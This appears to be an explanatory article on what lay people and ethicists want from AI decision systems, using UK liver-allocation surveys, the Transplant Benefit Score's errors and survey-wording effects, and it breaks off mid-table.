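# What the Public and Ethics Experts Want from AI Decision Systems

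## The four properties and how opinions about them are measured

AI decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or classify people to help institutions make decisions about them. Hospitals use them to help choose who receives a donor organ, courts to help decide who goes free before trial, and employers to pick candidates for interview. Some follow rules written by experts, while others use machine learning, which extracts patterns from large numbers of past cases. Many ethics guidelines and some laws call for such systems to be explainable and for a human to oversee them. In several surveys, however, lay people (people with no professional expertise in AI, in ethics or in the field of the decision) have put accuracy and consistency first when they had to choose. How far lay people disagree with the guidelines and laws depends on what these four terms mean and on how researchers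 ask their questions.

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank turns her down because a system predicts from her records that she will not repay, but in fact she would have repaid. Four properties of the bank's arrangements could help her, each in a different way.

### What each property gives the applicant

Accuracy is the share of decisions or predictions that turn out correct. Developers usually estimate it by keeping some past cases out of the training data and comparing the model's predictions for them with what happened, as Grote and Buchholz describe in *Shaking up the dogma*. A more accurate system would make the bank's mistake less likely, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan. A bank that lends to everybody is right 900 times. A bank that refuses 100 people, half of whom would have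 repaid, is also right 900 times (850 good loans and 50 correct refusals). Both banks are 90 percent accurate, but only the second turns away any of the 900 people who would have repaid. It turns away 50 of them, or about 5.6 percent, and this share is the false positive rate, the figure our applicant has most reason to care about.

Consistency means treating like cases alike, no matter who decides or when. If a bank's decisions are consistent, a loan applicant can be sure that a neighbour with the same income, debts and history would get the same answer, and that she would have done no better at another branch or on another day. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, as they could be if a bank refused everyone who moved house last year.

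In some settings, accuracy and consistency overlap. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* that an accurate allocation system may be one that predicts survival well or one that applies the agreed rule correctly. If the rule gives urgency 70 percent of the weight, a committee that favours likely survivors more than the rule allows is inaccurate in the second sense. If it does so only on some days, it is also inconsistent.

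Explainability is the ability to tell a person, in terms they understand, why a system reached its decision. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) propose that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A loan applicant might learn that the bank counted a debt she has already paid off, an error she can correct, or that it would have approved a smaller loan. Answers to the third question also let an outsider check whether the system makes consistent decisions.

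Human oversight means that a person can monitor, overrule or stop the system. For example, a loan officer could reopen the applicant's file, notice a pay rise missing from the database and reverse the refusal. The applicant also needs a way to reach that officer. Schmude et al. (2025) use the term "contestability" for what allows people to challenge and appeal a decision.

Oversight and explainability are easily confused, but a person can want one without the other. A bank could send every refused applicant a full list of reasons but employ nobody who can change the result, or it could let its officers overrule a system that none of them understands. Explanations do make it easier to overrule a system well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) observes that someone who knows a relevant fact that is not in the database cannot easily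 tell how much it should change a black box's score. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Some models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to follow their workings directly. For the rest, developers often use a post hoc explanation, which a second, simpler model produces after the decision by approximating the first. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe how one leading method, LIME, would treat a refused borrower. It fits a straight-line model that gives the same answer as the original model in that borrower's case, then reports the factors in the straight-line model, for example that the loan would have been approved if the borrower's income had been a certain percentage higher. A straight line can touch a curve at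 one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the next borrower gets a different line and a different explanation.

The explanation can also be wrong about the model. Rudin gives the example of a system that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, without using race. Because age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. That rule would be a false explanation of how the first system works.

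Even if the applicant gets a faithful explanation, she can still ask whether the refusal was right. Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which are what moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act, whatever moved the agent. Explanations are meant to give motivating reasons, and justifications are meant to give normative ones. A decision is therefore justifiable if there are good moral reasons for it, whether or not anyone knows the system's inner workings.

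Their examples show that people can understand how something works without having good reason to accept it, and the reverse. A simple, fully transparent system for ranking transplant patients could weigh all the proper factors and then cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Nobody should accept this system, even though everyone can understand it. Researchers still do not fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors have good grounds for prescribing it.

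The bank might justify its loan model on the grounds that it predicts repayment reliably, uses only factors the bank may properly use, and does not make errors that fall unfairly on one group. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats justification as being about the use of a model on everyone it might affect, and contestability as being about individual decisions. A bank could therefore give our applicant an excellent justification of its system as a whole while her file still wrongly listed the debt she had paid off.

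### Why accuracy and explainability are said to conflict

A bank could decide on loans with a short points score: two points for a missed payment in the past year, one for debts above half of yearly income, one for less than a year in the current job, and no loan at three points or more. An applicant can add up her own points and see which items led to a refusal. A deep network instead passes hundreds of variables through many layers of arithmetic, and her time in the job may count for or against her depending on dozens of other things. If repayment does depend on such combinations, the network will get some cases right that the score gets wrong, and a bank that insists on the score because it is clear will make those mistakes. This conflict is called the accuracy-explainability trade-off. Grote and Buchholz add that a proper trade-off requires two goals that nobody can satisfy together and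 a hard choice between them, so there is no trade-off if someone finds a simple model that predicts just as well. Whether the goals conflict is therefore an empirical question, and the answer varies by task. Rudin finds that simple models lose little or no accuracy in much work on structured data with meaningful features, while Babic and colleagues stress how hard it is to build simple models for text and images.

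### The expert position

Writers who contrast the public with "the experts" usually take the expert view from published ethics guidelines. The standard count of these guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), which found 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88 percent of them published after 2016. It sorted their contents under eleven principles, five of which appear in more than half of the documents.

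| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | consistency, non-discrimination, redress, challenge |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 (71%) | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | personal or private information |

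The figure of 73 doesn't quite show that experts demand explanations, though it is often used as shorthand for that. Transparency in this count covers much more than telling refused applicants why they were refused. It also includes measures such as publishing source code and disclosing investments in AI. Consistency falls under justice and fairness. Human oversight has no heading of its own, but it appears among the measures for achieving transparency and fairness. Accuracy is not one of the eleven principles, perhaps because the drafters took it for granted. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) had to add system performance themselves when they turned the list into a survey for *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*.

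The counts also don't rank the principles. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them, and they report that the same word meant very different things in different documents. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) later extended this kind of survey to 200 documents.

Guidelines are also an imperfect stand-in for the views of expert ethicists, people who work professionally on the ethics of technology or medicine, because companies issued 19 of the 84 and academic and research institutions only nine. Ethicists also disagree with each other. Bjerring and Busch, as summarised in *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot tell the patient why it recommends a treatment, so the patient cannot make an informed decision. Babic and colleagues reply to such arguments that explainability is neither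 necessary nor sufficient for using a system ethically. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) worry that black boxes also threaten justification, because without a rationale patients struggle to see whether a recommendation fits their own values. Savulescu also co-wrote the paper by Babic and colleagues, which shares this concern with justification but differs on how easily a black box can meet it.

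### Four ways of asking the public

The simplest way to measure opinion about a property is to ask people how important it is. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) had people rate on a five-point scale how important it was that an AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". Daniel, an invented respondent, rates accuracy, consistency, explainability and human oversight all "very important". He can do so because he doesn't have to choose between them, and the wording on explainability assumes the AI is already accurate. Ratings can show that people care about a property, and they are good for comparing settings, such as whether explanations matter more in parole than in sorting photographs. They don't measure what Daniel would give up. The guidelines have the same limit, because their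 drafters could list transparency next to every other principle without giving up any of them. Anyone who compares the 73 documents with a survey that forced people to choose is therefore comparing what drafters want with what respondents prefer when they can't have everything.

When people divide a fixed number of points among properties, giving more to one leaves less for the others. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues gave their respondents 100 points to divide among five characteristics of a decision-maker: accuracy, consistency, impartiality, interpretability and empathy. With our four properties, Daniel might put 40 on accuracy, 25 each on consistency and oversight, and 10 on explainability, which gives us an order. That order depends on the list, however, and the researchers acknowledge that a different set of characteristics might have led to a different conclusion. They asked about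 the power to overrule the system separately, so we cannot tell from the points where oversight would rank. We also cannot tell from an average how much people differ. A mean of 10 points for explanation could come from everyone giving 10, or from one person in ten giving all 100. Nor can we tell from Daniel's 10 points how many extra mistakes he would accept in return for an explanation.

A trade-off question gets closer to that. Suppose Daniel is offered one system that is right 95 times in 100 and explains nothing, and another that is right 80 times in 100 and explains everything. He chooses the first. This is consistent with his earlier rating, because he thinks explanations are very important but that making fifteen fewer mistakes per hundred is more important. If the two systems had been right 95 and 94 times, he might well have chosen the one that explains its decisions.

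So it matters how much of one property people must give up to get more of another, and many trade-off questions do not state a realistic amount. Nussberger and colleagues used a slider running from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to the opposite, which shows which property people favour but not how much of the other they would give up in a real case. Jakesch and colleagues asked which of two conflicting values developers should prioritise, such as safety or transparency, without giving quantities. Wording can also affect the answers. Nussberger and colleagues concede that defining accuracy in terms of fewer "mistakes" may have made it more attractive. Trade-off questions also imply that the two properties conflict, which may not be true of the system respondents are considering.

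Conjoint experiments are a more elaborate version. Daniel sees two systems side by side that differ at random on several features, such as whether accuracy is 85 or 92 percent, whether the system gives reasons, and whether an officer can overrule it. He picks one, then sees another pair. Researchers use thousands of such choices to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick a system. If an explanation adds 8 percentage points to that chance and each extra point of accuracy adds 2, then respondents on average treat an explanation as worth about four points of accuracy. The design can also weigh explanation and oversight separately. But the weights hold only for the range of values shown, and random combinations can include systems that nobody could build.

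All of these methods record Daniel's opinion after a few minutes' thought about a subject he may never have considered, whereas deliberation gives him more time. In a citizens' jury, a small, demographically balanced panel hears witnesses for several days, debates the question and votes. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two British juries of 18 people, each sitting for five days in February 2019. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and also tried to match national opinion on automated decisions. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave neutral accounts, while three outsiders checked the materials for bias.

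As a juror, Daniel might hear that explanations help people find faults in a system's data, which he hadn't considered when he used the slider. He would also have to defend his vote to someone who disagreed. Researchers learn his reasons as well as his choice. But 36 people are too few for a reliable national percentage, and after five days of evidence the jurors represent what the public might think if it had heard the same evidence, not what it thinks now. The organisers also chose the witnesses, and they set the accuracy of the competing systems to give jurors clear choices, not necessarily to match how real systems perform.

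## Allocating donor livers: a British survey and the ethicists' reply

A transplant is the only treatment for end-stage liver failure, and there are too few donor livers for everyone who needs one. Ranking the waiting patients is a moral choice as well as a medical one, because moving one patient up the list moves others down. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked British lay people what they wanted from whoever makes this choice, explanations came fourth out of five, lower than we might expect.

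### What 172 people wanted

The researchers ran their survey online in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They recruited 200 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. The remaining 172 each had 100 points to divide among the characteristics. On average, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Counting how many people ranked each characteristic first or last gave the same order, so the order was not due to a few extreme answers.

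Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues take this order as indirect support for using AI. Of their respondents, 82 percent expected AI to be less biased than humans and 89 percent expected it to be more consistent. The researchers also think AI is likely to be more accurate, but they accept that this is an empirical claim and that nobody should use an AI that does worse than a committee. When they asked ChatGPT to allocate livers, its answers were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

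When asked directly, 69.2 percent of respondents also found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable, compared with 84.3 percent for medicine in general. The 69.2 percent figure overstates their support, because the question did not mention a human alternative. The researchers left it out deliberately because earlier studies had found that people prefer human decision-makers when all else is equal, and they concede that this may have made the answers more positive. These respondents would tolerate AI, but some might still choose a transplant committee if offered one. Of all respondents, 10.5 percent said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped to allocate them. If they meant it, and if the rest of the country felt the same way, patients could lose more livers through lower donation than they would gain through better matching.

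Respondents' two main worries were that AI would be less likely than a human to consider the nuances of individual cases (73.3 percent) and that it would dehumanise healthcare (61.6 percent). In a regression that held the other attitudes fixed, fear of dehumanised care was the strongest predictor of whether respondents accepted AI. Beliefs about nuance and bias had weaker effects, and beliefs about consistency had no significant effect.

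Most respondents (87.2 percent) agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI. Since 69.2 percent found the AI acceptable, at least 56 percent must have held both views. Respondents could therefore give interpretability few points and still want human oversight. However, the override question was a simple rating, so it doesn't measure how many extra deaths respondents would accept to let a committee sometimes overrule a better prediction.

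These results come from a small pilot. The researchers calculate a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but this assumes a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers from an online panel. The researchers also describe the answers as relatively intuitive rather than considered. The order of the five characteristics is probably not a fluke, since it fits other evidence, including the votes of the 2019 citizens' juries on kidney matching, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

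### Do people want consistent decisions?

People do care about consistency, despite the regression result. They ranked it third, above interpretability. Almost everybody expected AI to be more consistent, so that expectation explains little about why some people accept AI and others reject it.

Consistency matters in organ allocation. Older scoring systems such as MELD, which estimates a patient's urgency from three blood tests, leave out many relevant factors, so clinicians and committees adjust the results. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that these adjustments can introduce inconsistency, bias and deliberate manipulation. An override brings back some of the same risk. If a committee moves one patient up despite a low score but does not do the same for a similar patient, the second patient has a fair complaint.

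Some people nevertheless see a benefit in inconsistency. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff and colleagues (2020) report on workshops they held about algorithmic decisions with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants valued variation between decision-makers because a person turned down by one official could try another. A single algorithm applied everywhere would give the same refusal each time.

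It is reasonable to want a second chance from another bank, since a second lender's approval takes nothing away from other applicants. A second chance is harder to defend for livers, because a patient approved by a more sympathetic committee receives an organ that would have gone to someone else, and patients who know how to find such committees would do best. Still, people who want a second chance may partly want somebody to look again at an unusual case, and a good appeals process could offer that without leaving the result to luck.

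### The argument that a fair queue needs explanations

The survey paper acknowledges that some ethicists consider explanations essential to a fair decision-making process. These ethicists grant that accuracy is also a matter of justice. If a system predicts survival better, patients gain more years of life from the same number of livers, and wasting scarce organs wrongs the people who could have lived.

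But even a perfectly accurate system leaves some patients without a liver. A doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, whereas patients who need a liver have conflicting interests, and reasonable people disagree about whether the sickest, the youngest or those likely to live longest should come first. A high total benefit gives a patient who loses out little reason to accept the result. She has more reason to accept it if the procedure treated her fairly, which philosophers call procedural fairness.

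On this view, a fair procedure requires that someone be answerable for the decision, that the decision be free of improper bias, and that the people affected be able to know its grounds. A black-box system threatens all three. Doctors cannot properly answer for a ranking they cannot explain, inspectors cannot easily see whether a harmless-looking variable is standing in for race or poverty, and patients cannot dispute reasons that nobody can give them. The conclusion is that a system for allocating scarce organs must be explainable as well as accurate.

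The step from the three conditions to explainability is the weakest. A hospital could name a person who is responsible for the system, test its results for bias and publish the rules it is meant to follow without explaining any single ranking. Whether that would be enough depends on what a patient ranked last is owed.

### What is owed to a patient low in the queue

Babic and colleagues answer that she is owed a justification. Their example is Tom, who needs a kidney and asks why an automated system has ranked him so low. A post hoc method such as LIME could only show him which factors lowered his score in a simplified model. This gives him no moral reason to accept his place, because the method is designed to achieve a close mathematical fit and cannot determine whether the factors it identifies ought to count.

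A justification would start from the factors that ought to count. The hospital would compare Tom's need, his chances of a successful transplant, his ability to cope with surgery and his expected survival with those of other patients. It would also make sure that his race and religion had played no part. Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what the judge was really thinking. They think people, not machines, should do this reasoning.

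They then fill in the rest of Tom's queue of 100 patients. The first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the other 50 go to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is black, is number 57. This ordering is hard to justify. Asking for a justification has a real advantage here, because an explanation of Tom's own score might never reveal the problem. The explanation could consist entirely of respectable medical facts, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at the whole queue.

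Yet there is a procedural reply to this. Suppose the queue as a whole is defensible, but Tom is at number 57 because a clerk typed in the wrong blood result. The general justification will sound convincing, but only an account of his own score will help him. Babic and colleagues also concede that institutions can use justifications to placate people. A hospital that already knows which decision it has to defend can usually find respectable reasons for it. To find out whether those reasons are good, somebody has to check that the system does what the justification claims.

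The philosopher Julian Savulescu co-wrote both the survey paper and this reply to the ethicists, so the two are not fully independent. They also differ on how much public opinion should count. According to the survey paper, its findings, if confirmed, would give AI in liver allocation "democratic legitimacy". Babic and colleagues reject "morality by majority rule" and point out that slavery would have been wrong even with unanimous support. The two positions are compatible if using a system requires both public support and good moral reasons. In that case, however, the survey cannot settle whether patients are owed explanations, no matter how many people take part.

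### The score that Britain uses

Britain already has a system on which to test these arguments. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how, before 2018, the country offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, introduced a national scheme built on the Transplant Benefit Score. The scheme covers livers from brain-dead donors, but livers from donors whose circulation has stopped still go to individual centres.

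"Super-urgent" patients come first. For the rest, a computer calculates a score for each patient whenever a liver becomes available, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper from May 2020, defines the score as the difference between two predictions:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival over five years with the transplant − expected survival while waiting

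Suppose an older patient can expect to live 300 of the next 1,825 days without a transplant and 1,600 with this liver. Her score is the difference, 1,300. A younger patient who can expect 900 days without it and 1,600 with it scores 700, so the older patient ranks higher. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if her doctors decline it, it goes to the next patient. British Liver Trust explains that a patient's score changes from one liver to the next because it also depends on the donor.

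The two predictions come from regression models, which assign each factor a weight and combine the weighted factors. A specialist can read the weights, so the score is interpretable in the technical sense, although no doctor could calculate it in her head. The score is a useful test of whether explainability protects patients, because the model went badly wrong even though people could inspect it.

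### Cancer that seemed to help patients live longer

The error concerned people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported that the score had rarely allocated livers to these patients in its first three years. These patients were also 58 percent more likely than those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated.

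In the letter, researchers investigated why by simulating patients with chronic liver disease, scoring them, and then scoring the same patients with cancer added. Adding cancer lowered their chances of an offer. A small tumour roughly doubled the score's estimate of how long a typical patient would survive without a transplant. Because the score subtracts this estimate, patients with cancer appeared to need a liver less.

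No doctor believes that a tumour helps people live longer. The score probably gives that result because it uses one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set of weights could look sensible alone, and the absurd result became visible only when someone scored the same patient with both.

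The models also had very little evidence about who would survive five years of waiting, because hardly anybody waits that long. A later NHS Blood and Transplant paper on the *National Liver Offering Scheme*, from November 2021, notes that most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list within two years.

### Was it transparency that exposed the error?

Concerns about the low number of offers to cancer patients predate the Lancet letter, which has "importance of transparency" in its title, so it is too simple to say that openness revealed a hidden fault. The scheme's own monitoring committee had already raised these concerns, and in November 2019, more than three years before the letter, the advisory group agreed to review these patients' access to transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant also updated the score's estimates in October 2022, before the letter appeared.

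The first warning came from counting who received livers. In the year from April 2018, cancer patients made up 21 percent of the waiting list but received 12 percent of transplants. This gap would have been visible even if no one could explain how the system reached its decisions, though monitoring of this kind does require people with access to the results and the authority to act on them.

The count could not show what was causing the shortfall. Openness helped here, because the letter's writers could enter invented patients and see what happened to their scores. In effect, they asked whether changing one factor would have changed the result, which is one of the three questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues want explanations to answer. A list of the main factors in a cancer patient's score would probably have looked reasonable, but any doctor would have been alarmed to read "you would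 have ranked higher without your tumour".

Monitoring therefore detected the error, while transparency made it public and helped outsiders understand it. A hospital can both publish its model and check the results, but if it had to choose, on this evidence it would do better to check the results.

### Younger patients and the five-year limit

Critics' other complaint is that the score disadvantages the young. The prediction stops at five years, so a 30-year-old who might gain four decades from a transplant gets no credit for most of them. Younger patients also tend to survive longer while waiting, which lowers their scores further. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most patients, whatever their age, can expect to live about four and a half of the first five years after a transplant, so the score mainly measures how soon a patient would die without one.

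This problem was foreseeable without a simulation. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit underestimated how much younger people stood to gain. The developers had published enough for outsiders to spot the flaw, but the scheme kept the limit. The developers had chosen five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. In Babic and colleagues' terms, this is a motivating reason, and it doesn't justify ranking a younger patient lower.

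The limit also conflicts with what the survey respondents wanted. Most thought that younger patients and patients who would gain more years of life should have priority, whether a committee or an AI made the decision. A system can thus predict five-year survival very accurately and still be inaccurate in the other sense, because it doesn't apply the values people want it to.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, was in a similar position to Tom. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a Financial Times investigation of November 2023. She learned by accident that the score existed, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the Lancet letter, and used it to see how strongly the score favoured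 older patients. She also found that no doctor could override the score and that there was no way to appeal.

Meredith's case supports both sides of the ethicists' dispute. She was owed a justification, and the official one was that each liver goes to the patient who will benefit most. That is true only if any benefit after five years is ignored. But she could not have challenged the claim without learning how the score worked. Even then, the explanation changed nothing, because the scheme lacked the human override that 87.2 percent of the survey's respondents wanted.

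In the score's defence, follow-up studies found that it saves more lives than the system it replaced, as Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge. A reader's comment beneath their essay cites a further reply in The Lancet, which argues that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do poorly after early transplants because the cancer returns. Some of the differences between groups may therefore be medically justified.

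Correcting one unfairness can also worsen another. To fix the cancer predictions, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians replaced the unreliable survival estimates with figures based on published research, then simulated a year of allocation. In the version they recommended, the share of transplants going to cancer patients rose from 12 to 15 percent. But cancer patients tend to be older. People under 50 received 163 of 559 livers in the real allocation and 135 of 556 in the simulation. The statisticians reported this shift towards older patients and still recommended the change. Explaining a decision to one patient cannot settle whether they were right, because that depends on how to weigh one group's chances against another's.

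In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations called for independent experts to review the calculation used to allocate livers and for the health service to present it in a way the public can understand. They also wanted the health service to reconsider the weight given to age and to consider quality of life on the waiting list, which most of the survey's respondents had also thought relevant. The organisations argue that secrecy damages patients' trust in their doctors. People with liver disease may well care more about explanations than an online panel does, though nobody asked these organisations to choose between a clearer score and a more accurate one.

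The formal review of the scheme was complete by the end of 2025, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Lancet letter about the cancer error, is one of the two people leading the implementation.

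## How the wording of survey questions changes the ranking

In the British liver survey, accuracy came first and interpretability fourth. In a much larger survey of UK adults in November 2024, only 8 percent thought accuracy mattered more than explanation in AI decisions. The topic may explain some of this gap, since the first survey was about livers and the second about AI decisions in general. But the questions also differed, and in other surveys too, what ranks first depends heavily on how researchers word the question.

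### From ratings to a trade-off

Nussberger and colleagues used both ratings and trade-off questions in seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 American users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in twenty different uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

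Half of these participants read that the AI made a recommendation to a person, and the other half read that it decided on the person's behalf. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. People apparently want explanations even when a human makes the final decision.

The second and third studies used samples that matched the American and British populations by age, gender and race (258 and 246 people). The researchers also replaced "explainable" with "understandable" to see whether the word mattered. The average ratings were almost the same in the two countries, 3.70 and 3.68. Nine independent raters sorted the uses of AI by how high the stakes were and by whether the AI was handing out something scarce. Participants rated understandable AI about 1.5 points more important in high-stakes uses than in low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points more important in uses that involved scarcity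 than in those that didn't. Nearly all the uses that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so these studies could not separate the two effects.

The fourth study varied stakes and scarcity separately. Its 84 participants considered five decisions, such as who gets a flu vaccine, with high or low stakes and a scarce or plentiful resource. High stakes raised the importance of explanations by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other.

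In the fifth study, 261 Americans rated the importance of explanations for four systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The average rating was at least 3.72 at every level and fell only slightly as accuracy rose, even though the least accurate system makes four times as many errors as the most accurate one. Nussberger and colleagues conclude that people value explanations in their own right. But people could give a high rating without giving anything up, and the last two studies introduced a tradeoff.

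### How strong is the preference for accuracy?

In the sixth and seventh studies, participants used a slider that ran from complete accuracy with no explanation to complete explanation with no accuracy. Zero meant no preference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 Mechanical Turk users and −0.32 among 1,344 Americans in a nationally representative sample.

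The article's text does not give the numbers at the two ends of the slider, so we cannot convert these averages into a share of its length. We can, however, compare them with how much people's answers varied. The article reports a t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. The 1,344 people in the seventh study gave five answers each, 6,720 in all, so:

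standard deviation = (0.32 ÷ 19.0) × √6,720 ≈ 1.38

The average preference for accuracy was therefore 0.32 ÷ 1.38, or about 0.23 standard deviations. The same calculation for the sixth study gives 0.26. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly six in ten would favor accuracy and four in ten would favor explanation. This is only a rough guide, because slider answers often don't follow a bell curve. It suggests a modest preference and a lot of disagreement.

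The t-statistic also treats each person's answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. This does not change the conclusion, because even if each person had given the same answer every time, the average would still be about 8.5 standard errors from zero in the seventh study and 2.7 in the sixth.

High stakes and scarcity both moved people slightly further towards accuracy, but these effects also depended on how the question was presented. For the seventh study, Nussberger and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity, which they call extremely small. Dividing the raw shifts of 0.28 and 0.15 by the standard deviation above gives about 0.2 and 0.1, which is larger but still small. The effects were bigger in the sixth study, where each person saw every version of a decision and could compare them. Scarcity no longer had a significant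 effect in an extra experiment that did not mention how far stakes and scarcity could vary.

High stakes make people rate explanations as more important, but also make them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. Both answers make sense if high stakes increase the importance of accuracy even more. For example, when a deadly flu replaces a mild one, wrong decisions and unexplained decisions about vaccines both become worse, but wrong decisions may become worse by more. Participants did not rate the importance of accuracy by itself, so we can't check whether this explains their answers.

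### What the slider left out

The descriptions at the ends of the slider probably biased answers towards accuracy. In the vaccine example, the AI at the explainable end gives vaccines to the wrong people and tells everyone exactly why. Its explanations would mainly help people see that it should be switched off. One of the main reasons to want explanations is to catch errors, and the AI at the other end never makes any.

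Nussberger and colleagues excluded systems below 60 percent accuracy from the fifth study because they considered an AI close to chance undesirable anyway. But much of the slider may cover such systems. Its intermediate positions had no figures attached, so a participant could not say that she wanted an AI to be right at least nine times in ten but would gladly accept 92 percent accuracy instead of 95 in exchange for a good explanation. She would probably move the slider towards accuracy, and the researchers would count her as someone who gives up explanations.

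The definitions also favored accuracy. Participants read that "the more accurate an AI, the fewer mistakes it makes", and that they could better understand the decisions of a more explainable AI. The first definition linked accuracy to preventing harm, but the second included no practical benefit of understanding a decision. More balanced definitions might have added that people can find and correct more of an explainable system's mistakes.

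Both choices could have made the preference for accuracy look stronger than it is. But the slider may have hidden some of that preference, because its button started in the middle and people who were unsure could leave it near there.

### Danish ratings of five safeguards

*Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (Holm and Ploug, 2023) reports a different order. In December 2021, 643 Danish adults considered eight situations in which an AI system makes a decision about them. For each situation, they rated how far they agreed that each of five safeguards was important to them, from 1 ("completely agree") to 5 ("completely disagree"), so lower scores mean greater importance.

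| Decision | AI does not discriminate | A human is responsible | A human can explain | AI performs at least as well as a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 1.53 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| Police investigation of a burglary | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Early retirement pension | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.69 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Nursery place | 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.74 |
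| Consumer loan | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Car insurance premium | 1.60 | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Parking ticket | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| **Mean** | **1.58** | **1.65** | **1.66** | **1.70** |

The fifth safeguard, knowing that AI was involved, had a mean of 1.81. Explanation ranks above performance in the overall means and in six of the eight situations, but the overall gap is only 0.04 points. For most items, more than half of respondents gave the strongest answer, so small differences between means depend mostly on the minority who gave a weaker one.

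Even a large gap would not show what people would give up. Two people can completely agree with every statement even if one would accept ten more wrong diagnoses in every hundred for a doctor who can explain the result and the other would not accept even one more. Holm and Ploug acknowledge that their design cannot be used to study trade-offs and recommend choice experiments instead. They had already helped run one, a Danish conjoint experiment on health care.

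The wording also makes it hard to compare these ratings with the slider. The performance statement requires only that the AI do at least as well as a human, so someone can completely agree with it and still turn down the most accurate system available. The explanation statement requires a human who can explain, so people who mainly want a human involved may also agree with it.

Of the five safeguards, human responsibility varied the most between situations, from 1.36 for a medical diagnosis to 1.90 for a parking ticket. Respondents rated the safeguards as more important when they had less trust in the human decision-makers, so support for human responsibility may not reflect confidence in human judgement. Some respondents may want a human to be responsible so that there is somebody to blame.

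### Four statements put to the British public

The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) told British adults that many AI systems are meant to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system made a decision. It then asked them to pick the statement closest to their own opinion.

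| Statement, shortened | Share |
|---|---|
| The most accurate decision is more important than an explanation | 10% |
| In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if the decision is less accurate | 26% |
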